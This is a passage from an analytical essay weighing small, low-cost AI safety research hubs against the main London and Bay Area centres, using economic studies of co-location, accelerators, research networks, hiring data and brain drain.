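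Results from American universities suggest that the benefit of good local colleagues shrank as communication improved. Kim, Morse and Zingales (2006), in *Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?*, studied economists and finance professors who had worked at a top-25 university. Being at an elite university raised their productivity in the 1970s, raised it less in the 1980s and had no effect in the 1990s. Kim et al. attribute this decline to the reduced importance of working near productive colleagues. Salaries rose most where the benefit had fallen most, perhaps because good colleagues no longer made up for lower pay.

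Waldinger doubts that explanation because the scientists he studied gained nothing from their local colleagues either, even though they had no email or cheap telephone calls. He also points out that Kim and colleagues did not account for strong researchers choosing strong departments. Still, neither study found that experienced academics needed to be in a particular place. Economists, like many people who work on AI policy or theory, also need little equipment.

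### A nearby desk or a cheap flight

Being in the same city may not be enough to make people talk to each other. *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied 251 start-ups in one of the largest technology co-working spaces in the United States, which had five floors and more than 200 rooms. Managers gave each vacant office to a company on the waiting list, so companies did not choose their neighbours.

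Roche and colleagues tracked which tools the start-ups used to build and run their websites. A start-up was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool from another if their offices were within 20 metres of each other on foot. Beyond that distance, start-ups on the same floor had no more influence on each other than those on different floors. If the route between two offices passed through a kitchen or other shared area, the effect extended to about 30 metres.

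Neighbours mattered most when there were many similar tools to choose from, and not at all when there were few. This makes sense, because a company that has tried a tool can warn others about problems that the tool's website doesn't mention. An AI safety researcher choosing between several ways to measure deception in a language model could benefit from similar advice.

About 250 people attended the co-working space's weekly Friday lunch. Companies near one another were more likely to go to the same lunches, and the effects of proximity were largest between companies that went together but were otherwise dissimilar. Start-ups surrounded by a moderate variety of others were also more likely to raise money, but only if they socialised. These findings support holding shared meals, as LISA, Constellation and CEEALAR do, although choosing website software is much simpler than choosing a research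 problem.

Cheap flights may help people who already know whom they want to work with as much as working near each other would. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) studied scientific collaboration after the low-cost airline Southwest opened new routes between American cities. They looked mainly at chemists, who often need one another's equipment, but also checked other fields, including mathematics. Collaboration between scientists at the two ends of a new route rose by 30% to 110%, depending on the estimate.

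The increase was greatest for good scientists with weaker colleagues at home, who are in much the same position as a strong researcher at a small hub. So flights seem a sensible way to spend some of what such a hub saves. One more return flight costs about $1,500, which is less than a fifth of what Cape Town saves per fellow over three months, though the visitor would also need somewhere to stay in London.

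### Money and a desk without teaching

Start-Up Chile offered people money and a desk to move to a cheaper place, a situation none of the studies so far looked at. The Chilean government began the programme in 2010 to bring founders of young companies from around the world to Santiago. Each accepted company received about $40,000, without giving up any shares, and space in a shared office for about six months.

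After they arrived, companies in Start-Up Chile could compete for a place in a smaller group that also received what economists later called schooling. Its members met regularly with the programme's staff, got advice from experienced business people and other founders, and had goals on which they had to report. This group therefore received something closer to a fellowship, while the other companies received what a basic low-cost hub provides.

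Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, used the selection process to separate an accelerator programme's effect from the quality of the companies it chose. Judges scored each application, and the programme had a limited number of places. A company that only just got in was probably very similar to one that only just missed out, so a later difference between them is likely to be an effect of the programme. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is more reliable than comparing all the accepted companies with all the rejected ones, because the accepted companies would probably have done better anyway.

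At that cut-off, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that money and a desk improved a company's performance. They made the same comparison at the cut-off for schooling, where companies on both sides already had the money and the desk. The companies that also got schooling raised significantly more money and grew larger.

If this holds for research, a hub that offers only cheap desks will achieve little, which fits what happened in Belgrade. It would also support the people who wanted CEEALAR to add mentors and shared milestones to its open-ended stays. A programme short of money should be slow to cut its research managers, who accounted for only 9% of the Cape Town budget.

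This comparison needs care because the design measures the effect only on companies near the cut-off, and the strongest applicants may have gained more from the money and desks than the weakest ones who got in. Finding no evidence of an effect also doesn't prove that there was none. Some of the benefit of schooling may have come from winning the place, since investors might have been impressed that the programme had chosen the company twice.

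Start-ups that missed out in Chile could also look for investors at home. Someone without savings who can't get a place at CEEALAR may have to take an ordinary job and give up research. Money and a bed could make a large difference to that person, even if they did nothing for a company with other options. The Chilean result applies better to people who could work on AI safety anyway and are deciding where to do it.

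### Whether separate hubs reduce groupthink

The field might benefit from having more small hubs even if researchers get less done in them. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that a field concentrated in a few places is prone to groupthink and neglects new ideas. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman had already described one way this could happen.

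In Zollman's model, researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever they currently think is better, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They learn about the new method only when someone uses it, so if it is better but unlucky early results lead everyone to abandon it, they will never find out.

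Zollman simulated groups of researchers with different patterns of communication. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed faster, but were more likely to give up the better method, than groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only the results of their two neighbours.

Suppose four researchers know that an old method works half the time and that a new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. They begin 60% confident that the new method is better, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The new method is in fact better, but when each researcher tests it once in the first month, three tests fail and only one succeeds.

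If all four share their results, the odds fall to 0.67 to 1, so they are only 40% confident and all go back to the old method for good. Suppose instead that they work in two hubs of two that don't communicate. One hub sees two failures and goes back to the old method. The other sees one success and one failure, which cancel out, so it carries on. If its next 12 tests produce eight successes and it then shares its results with the first hub, the combined results give odds of 3.4 to 1. Everyone is then 77% confident and uses the better method.

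The table shows how often the researchers would wrongly give up the new method after the first month. In the last column, both hubs have given it up.

| Tests per researcher | All four share results | Two separate hubs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Separation protects bad ideas as well as good ones. If the new method is the worse kind and each researcher tests it once, four people who share their results have a 48% chance of dropping it after the first month, while the chance that both separate hubs drop it is only 13%.

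The lower rows of the table show the main problem with using the model to argue for more hubs. When researchers run 50 tests each, they almost never make the mistake, so separating them prevents very few errors. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that less communication helped only when learning was hard, with few researchers, few tests and little difference between the two methods. In other cases, well-connected groups were about as likely to find the truth and did so sooner.

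The argument for separate groups is strongest for questions in AI safety that are hard to test. Nobody can repeatedly test whether a line of research will prevent a catastrophe, so a few discouraging papers could lead the whole field to abandon a good one. When a question is easy to test, there is little reason to keep the results from anyone. For example, a researcher can run a new method for detecting deception thousands of times in an afternoon.

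But a hub in another city isn't separate in the way Zollman's model requires, because its members read the same papers and forum posts as researchers elsewhere, on the day they appear. Hubs may also depend on the same funders, so if a funder loses interest in a line of research, hubs in four countries may have to drop it at the same time.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that working side by side makes people's research more alike. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied a Paris university campus where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move. Those that ended up together became more similar in their topics and the papers they cited, while those that moved apart diverged. Laboratories that had been neighbours also kept collaborating after they separated, which is encouraging for people who want to leave a main hub after making contacts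 there.

Eminent researchers can also narrow a field. In a second study of scientists who died early, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after the death, people who had never worked with the scientist published more in his or her field. These outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A new hub might make it easier to disagree with the leading figures in Berkeley, but only if its members don't need those figures' approval to get grants.

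### Whether London and the Bay Area disagree

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* says that the British and Bay Area communities already have distinct identities and priorities, and that debate between them improves the work of both, but it gives no examples. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes almost the opposite, a single close network in London and the Bay Area whose members often work, live and socialise together.

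Transformer's main concern is that people in this network share funders as well as friends. Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had some reason not to make this criticism. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, explained that such networks last because it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet.

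The article's main example of a fashion is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Academics who study language also complained that newcomers to the subject kept rediscovering existing methods. Hendrycks was therefore criticizing a Bay Area fashion while working in the Bay Area, and other criticism came from universities, not from another hub.

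Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. This could mean that researchers in London and San Francisco had reached different conclusions, but it could equally reflect a difference between two companies. The two cities also have different employers, so their researchers may do different work even if they share the same beliefs.

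The claim that the two hubs correct each other's mistakes is so far only an impression, but it would not be hard to investigate properly. Someone could compare the topics and references of papers from LISA and Constellation, as Catalini did for the laboratories in Paris, or ask people in both offices which lines of research they would fund.

People in a hub are more likely to think differently if their money and colleagues come from elsewhere, as at the African Hub in Cape Town. Residents of a house in Blackpool who apply to the usual AI safety donors for their next grant have less freedom to do so, even though they live far from California.

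### A hub of ten to twenty people

The studies of inventors are the least useful for planning a hub of this size. They compare whole cities over decades, and much of the benefit of a large city may come from employers, suppliers and investors, which 20 researchers in a shared office can't replace. The estimated loss of 20% from leaving a hub of 500 people is therefore very uncertain. The loss could be close to zero if Moretti's result reflects who moves to large clusters, or above 20% if clusters matter more as they grow.

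Roche and colleagues' results apply much more directly. Twenty desks fit easily within 20 metres, so everyone in a small hub can have neighbours that close, as only some tenants of a large building do. The hub still needs a kitchen or a regular lunch, and enough people on an ordinary day, which Belgrade's office lacked.

A small hub can't easily offer researchers a colleague who works on the same problem. Suppose one AI safety researcher in 50 can give useful advice on a particular subject. A researcher in a randomly chosen group of 15 has about a 25% chance that at least one of the other 14 can do so. In an office of 150, the chance is about 95%. A small hub can improve these odds by choosing a theme, as the Cape Town fellowship did with cooperative AI, but it then loses some of the variety that helped start-ups learn from their neighbours.

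Established researchers can probably do without a local expert if they keep their collaborators and visit them. The findings on co-authors and cheap flights apply to a hub of any size because they concern individual working relationships. A team that moves together keeps those relationships and avoids most of the penalty that Lin and colleagues found for remote work.

A bad choice of hub is most likely to harm newcomers. The students Waldinger studied needed good professors in their own department, and junior members of remote teams had less say in what the team studied. The companies in Chile that benefited had regular advice and goals as well as desks. A hub for beginners should therefore recruit at least one or two experienced researchers before it rents a larger office, even if paying them uses up much of what it saves on rent.

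## Access to mentors, funders and jobs from a cheaper hub

A small hub will struggle to recruit experienced researchers, because even the main hubs don't have enough of them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people the field needed. They said there were plenty of talented newcomers but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so some organisations hire slowly even when they have money to spend.

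Those organisations mostly want people who can work with little supervision from the start. They identify such people by having worked with them before, or through a strong recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they trust. The interviewees gave this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since professors tend to praise all their students highly.

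Cheap office space gives a newcomer time to work, but it doesn't provide a supervisor or a recommendation that a London employer would trust. This fits the result from Start-Up Chile, where companies benefited from advice and goals but not measurably from funding and office space.

MATS has an interest in these answers because its fellowship supplies both mentors and recommendations. It also chose the interviewees and describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. Its former fellows put a little less emphasis on recommendations. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor.

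### What employers could learn from a cheap hub

Some of the people MATS interviewed said that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can do research independently or only under close supervision. CEEALAR's managers in Blackpool see residents every day, sometimes for a year. In its 2025 appeal, CEEALAR proposed giving partner organisations first access to these residents when hiring or making grants. That could be useful, but a manager who isn't a researcher can judge someone's reliability better than the quality of their ideas.

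Interviewees also suggested that mentors fill in a standard assessment of each fellow, covering speed, communication, independence and "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions. An employer in Berkeley could read it without having met the fellow, so it might help people in distant hubs more than those who already know the employer's staff. Some organisations wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. For someone in Belgrade, a month in London is a much smaller commitment than a move, provided the employer pays for it.

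The interviewees expected less demand within two to five years for juniors who mostly carry out other people's plans, because AI would do more of that work. They also found that senior engineers benefited more from AI tools, since they notice when generated code is badly designed and juniors often accept it. A hub that only teaches beginners to run experiments may therefore prepare them for jobs that are becoming scarcer. Beginners need practice in choosing what to study, which is the part of research that junior members of remote teams do least.

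### Borrowing mentors from abroad

The Cape Town fellowship lacked senior researchers, so it recruited mentors from elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors for the ten fellows, including Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto. None of the eight works for a South African institution. The fellowship's research managers gave the fellows day-to-day guidance and career coaching, and at least one assistant mentor attended the opening retreat in person.

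This gives a fellow expert supervision and possibly a recommendation from someone employers abroad have heard of, neither of which comes with a cheap desk. It is probably the best option for a hub that can't yet attract senior staff. Several of the mentors are university professors who might not otherwise have supervised newcomers to AI safety. If they wouldn't have, the fellowship added to the field's supply of mentors. If they would have, it only moved their time from one group of newcomers to another.

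Time zones limit where a hub can recruit remote mentors. Cape Town is at most two hours ahead of London but nine or ten ahead of San Francisco, so a morning meeting in California falls in the South African evening. The mentors' commitment also ends with the programme, so a fellow who stays in Cape Town afterwards has to persuade a busy mentor on another continent to keep advising them.

### How many jobs require a move

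The 80,000 Hours job board gives a rough idea of how many vacancies require someone to be in a main hub, though no exact count exists. In November 2026 it listed 279 open roles at 27 employers and programmes, each tagged with its hiring regions. The table groups the roles by those tags.

| Where the employer hires | Open roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the US West Coast, Britain or both | 154 | 55% |
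| The US East Coast, in some cases with the West Coast or Britain | 64 | 23% |
| Remotely from any country, in most cases with offices too | 53 | 19% |
| Elsewhere in Europe, or no region given | 8 | 3% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 95 of the 154 roles in the first row. Most of the 53 roles at employers that hire worldwide were at smaller organisations, such as FAR AI with 17 and the forecasting group Epoch AI with nine. A researcher in Nairobi can apply for those 53 roles but would compete with people around the world who also want to work remotely.

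The tags describe employers, so some of the 53 roles may still require working in Berkeley, and a few of the others may be remote. The tags are also imprecise. For example, the board tags ERA, which runs its fellowship in Cambridge, as hiring in Europe outside Britain. The selection of employers probably exaggerates the concentration too. The three large AI companies had 34% of these roles, but *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that a broader group of AI companies posted only 18% of roles across 540 organisations over three years.

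Even employers that allow remote work often prefer people in a main hub. In one advertisement, 80,000 Hours favoured applicants who lived in or would move to the Bay Area, Washington or London, because many of the organisations it serves are there. For another job, with a September 2026 deadline, it offered £93,000 to £109,000 in London and £81,000 to £94,000 to remote staff outside the United States. The remote salary is about 13% lower, but the difference in rent between London and Blackpool is much larger, so someone who gets a remote job like that can live very well in a cheap hub.

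Some posts allow remote work only within one country. Anthropic offers its safety fellowship in London, San Francisco and Ontario, or remotely in the United States, so someone in Buenos Aires would have to move to take part. Preparing for a policy job from a distance can be even harder. The employers MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works, and that people learn this mainly from mentors and placements inside it. A hub in Cape Town might arrange a placement with the South African government, but not easily with the US Congress.

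### Where former fellows work

Christopher Clay's *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?* is the largest dataset on what people do after AI safety fellowships. It covers 647 alumni, and Clay estimates that about 80% of them still work in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. About 30 worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. MATS also says that about 80% of its own alumni work in AI safety or security.

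Clay made the estimate quickly, with AI tools and without a formal definition of AI safety work, and several readers were surprised that it was so high. The dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, who are probably more likely than other alumni to have stayed in the field. It also doesn't include the cities they live in. LinkedIn profiles usually give a location, so somebody could add this and count the alumni who work outside the main hubs.

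The dataset is somewhat encouraging for people who start at home. Thirteen fellows had moved directly between MATS and the remote programme SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, which is also online. Some of them may have done MATS first. The true numbers could be higher, because people often leave less selective programmes off their profiles. Either way, they are small compared with the 218 MATS alumni in the dataset.

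### Leaving the main hub after MATS

Most MATS fellows apply to extend their research when the main programme ends, which is a natural time to move somewhere cheaper. An earlier version of MATS's rules encouraged them to work from London, Berkeley, Boston or Washington, with London as the default. The current rules "strongly encourage" Berkeley, London or Washington. They no longer mention Boston or make London the default, and they allow fellows to work remotely if their mentor endorses it. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows typically work from MATS's offices or other approved locations.

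A change in funding has made it easier for MATS fellows to leave Berkeley. Fellows used to have to raise money for their living costs, housing and office during the program's extension. MATS now arranges a stipend, housing and compute for six to 12 months, and accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply. A fellow could therefore spend 12 weeks meeting people in Berkeley and then up to a year in a cheaper city with the same mentor. This fits economists' finding that co-authors often keep working together after one of them moves, but the option is open only to people who got into MATS.

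In 2024, 36 fellows took part in one of these extensions. According to MATS, 45% used LISA's office in London, 11% worked in Berkeley and the rest worked remotely, mainly for visa or personal reasons. Some remote fellows in the United States preferred not to be in Berkeley. Of the fellows who signed up for a desk at LISA, 58% used it regularly and 17% rarely went there.

Working in a main hub did not guarantee a job. Of the 18 fellows who reported what they were doing five months after the extension, 61% worked full time on AI safety and three were unemployed. Most fellows aimed to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow achieving this aim. In an earlier survey, mostly of fellows at LISA, between 30% and 50% worried about visas or location, including the lack of openings outside the Bay Area.

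MATS did not report results separately for London and remote fellows. Each group had about 16 people, so only a very large difference would have been informative. Later cohorts are big enough for a better comparison.

### Being seen by funders

Austin Chen, a founder of Manifund, has liked the idea of CEEALAR since 2018. When he gave it $1,050 in 2024, his main complaint was that Blackpool was too far for people in the Bay Area to visit. He invited anyone planning something similar in California to apply for funding. Another donor wanted CEEALAR or a sister house to be near a major American airport, so that residents could buy a $300 pass for several months of unlimited flights and meet people across the country.

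In 2023, CEEALAR's operations manager answered a similar worry by writing that Blackpool is three or four hours from London by train, much closer than the places many guests come from. That helps a resident from India who wants to meet researchers in London, but does little for one who needs a funder in San Francisco to notice their work.

Distance doesn't stop all funding. Chen had never visited CEEALAR when he donated, though he called his gift a token. A funder may need to know much more before it gives $50,000 to a newcomer. If it has met the applicant several times, it can judge how they respond to criticism and ask about a weak part of the plan. Otherwise the applicant may hear about the funder's doubts too late, as Apart Research did.

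Research on venture capital, in which investors buy part of a young company and then help guide it, suggests that visits also matter after a grant. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend's *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* found that when new airline routes shortened the journey between investors and companies they already partly owned, the companies became more innovative and were more likely to reach a successful sale or stock-market listing. Almost 90% of the investors surveyed said direct flights led to more contact with companies. The study covered nearly 23,000 start-ups over 30 years, according to MIT News.

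Because the investors had already chosen these companies, the result can't be due to investors picking better companies nearby. But the result may not apply to AI safety grants, because venture capitalists often sit on a company's board and can replace its managers, while a funder that makes hundreds of small grants may never speak to most of the recipients again. Being easier to reach would help a cheap hub only if its funders visited.

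Some distant hubs have raised money anyway. The Cape Town fellowship had support from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation also oversaw the research, so other donors didn't have to rely only on what they could learn about a new team in South Africa. A hub without such a partner could send its director to San Francisco and London once or twice a year. One $1,500 flight could help every resident whose work the director describes there, and it costs far less than moving them all.

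Most of the evidence that funders favour people they have met comes from individual accounts like these. Funders could test this claim by publishing acceptance rates by applicants' location, ideally for applications that reviewers scored similarly.

### A first step or a lasting centre

If the jobs and funders stay where they are, a good cheap hub will lose many of its best people. Whether that counts as success depends on the hub's purpose. CEEALAR expects most of its impact to come from what people do after they leave, and it counts an assistant at Anthropic and a contractor for OpenAI among its successes. By that standard, the Belgrade hub did well when one of its few regular users became a candidate for a job at Timaeus, even if it meant losing that person.

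Others want cheap hubs to last. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the Cape Town fellowship partly as an investment in AI safety in Africa, and the hope in *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* is that new organisations will create jobs for people who can't move. A lasting hub needs experienced people to stay and teach. Low rent and good company can attract some, at least for a while. David Moss and his wife lived in Blackpool for just over a year, largely because of the EA Hotel, and he preferred it to London even apart from the cost.

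A hub may not need to keep many of the people it trains. Suppose it takes ten newcomers at a time, twice a year, and each experienced researcher can supervise three of them. It then needs four experienced researchers. If they stay for an average of two years, it has to replace two a year, or 10% of the 20 newcomers it trains. If they stay for only one year, it has to replace four, or 20%. The other newcomers could leave without harming the hub. Finding qualified replacements is harder, because someone who has just finished a three-month fellowship isn't ready to supervise anyone. The hub therefore also has to recruit experienced people or persuade former fellows to return later.

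Losing an organiser can do more damage than losing a researcher. *Changes in Community Dynamics* warns that organisations in the Bay Area and Oxford increasingly hire people who have run successful local groups. If many groups lose their organisers at once, the supply of newcomers to the main hubs could collapse. A hub where one volunteer does most of the work, as in Belgrade, is especially vulnerable. It can reduce the risk by training a successor early, as student societies do because their members will graduate.

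### When people leave poorer countries

Economists have long discussed the same worry as "brain drain". In many poorer and smaller countries, 10% to 50% of highly skilled people such as scientists and engineers emigrate. A country with few AI researchers may lose the ones who could have taught students or advised its government. Its taxpayers may also have paid for these researchers' education, even if foreign donors paid for the fellowship that led them abroad.

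One reply is that people achieve more when they move. The IMF (2021) reports on research into former medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those who moved to the United States were four to six times as productive in mathematics as those who stayed in their home country, and those who moved to Britain were more than twice as productive. The comparison accounts for how well they did as teenagers. Part of the gap arose because migrants were more likely to become academics. The most ambitious medallists may also have been the most willing to move.

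Many people who want to study in the United States can't afford to. According to *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science*, about two in three of the most talented young people in developing countries would like to take their first degree there, but only one in four do. A cheap hub or a remote programme might give some of those who miss out another chance later.

Another reply is that the chance to leave can increase the number of skilled people at home. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that separate the effects of emigration from its causes. When the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006, about 27,000 Filipino nurses moved there, but about 114,000 people in the Philippines qualified as nurses. Looser limits on H-1B visas also led more Indians to study computer science, and many of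 them ended up working in India. Emigrants also send money home, pass on knowledge and sometimes return.

This reply is weaker for AI safety than for nursing. Private colleges in the Philippines could open more nursing courses quickly, but a hub can't easily find more mentors, and its most experienced members are often the ones who leave. Batista and colleagues also accept that departures can harm science at home in the short term. Most of the evidence comes from a few large middle-income countries, so it may not apply to places with weaker universities.

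But some of the benefit could still occur. If a few dozen of Cape Town's many unsuccessful applicants learned machine learning to apply, they can use it in ordinary jobs at home. The people who leave usually benefit too, as skilled emigrants often more than double their incomes. It would be hard to justify a hub that tried to keep them from leaving for the hub's own benefit.

### The records a hub would need

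To tell which kind of success it is having, a hub would have to record where each person lived when they arrived and where they lived and worked some years later. Counts of desks or graduates don't show this. CEEALAR's planned follow-ups after six, 12 and 24 months are a good start, but two years may be too short to see whether people who left come back. The hub should also publish the response rate and look up former members who don't reply.

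The most useful numbers for a hub intended as a first step are how many people find safety jobs or longer grants, how long this takes, and how many run out of money first. If a hub is meant to last, it is more useful to know how many experienced researchers live nearby, how long they stay, and how many newcomers have a local supervisor. Such a hub should also count former members abroad who mentor newcomers or send work back, because this help can partly make up for their departure.

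None of these numbers shows what people would have done without the hub. To find out, a hub could follow applicants it narrowly rejected, as the economists did in Chile. A hub with ten fellows a year would need a long time to collect enough cases, so several small programmes would learn more by asking the same questions and combining their answers.
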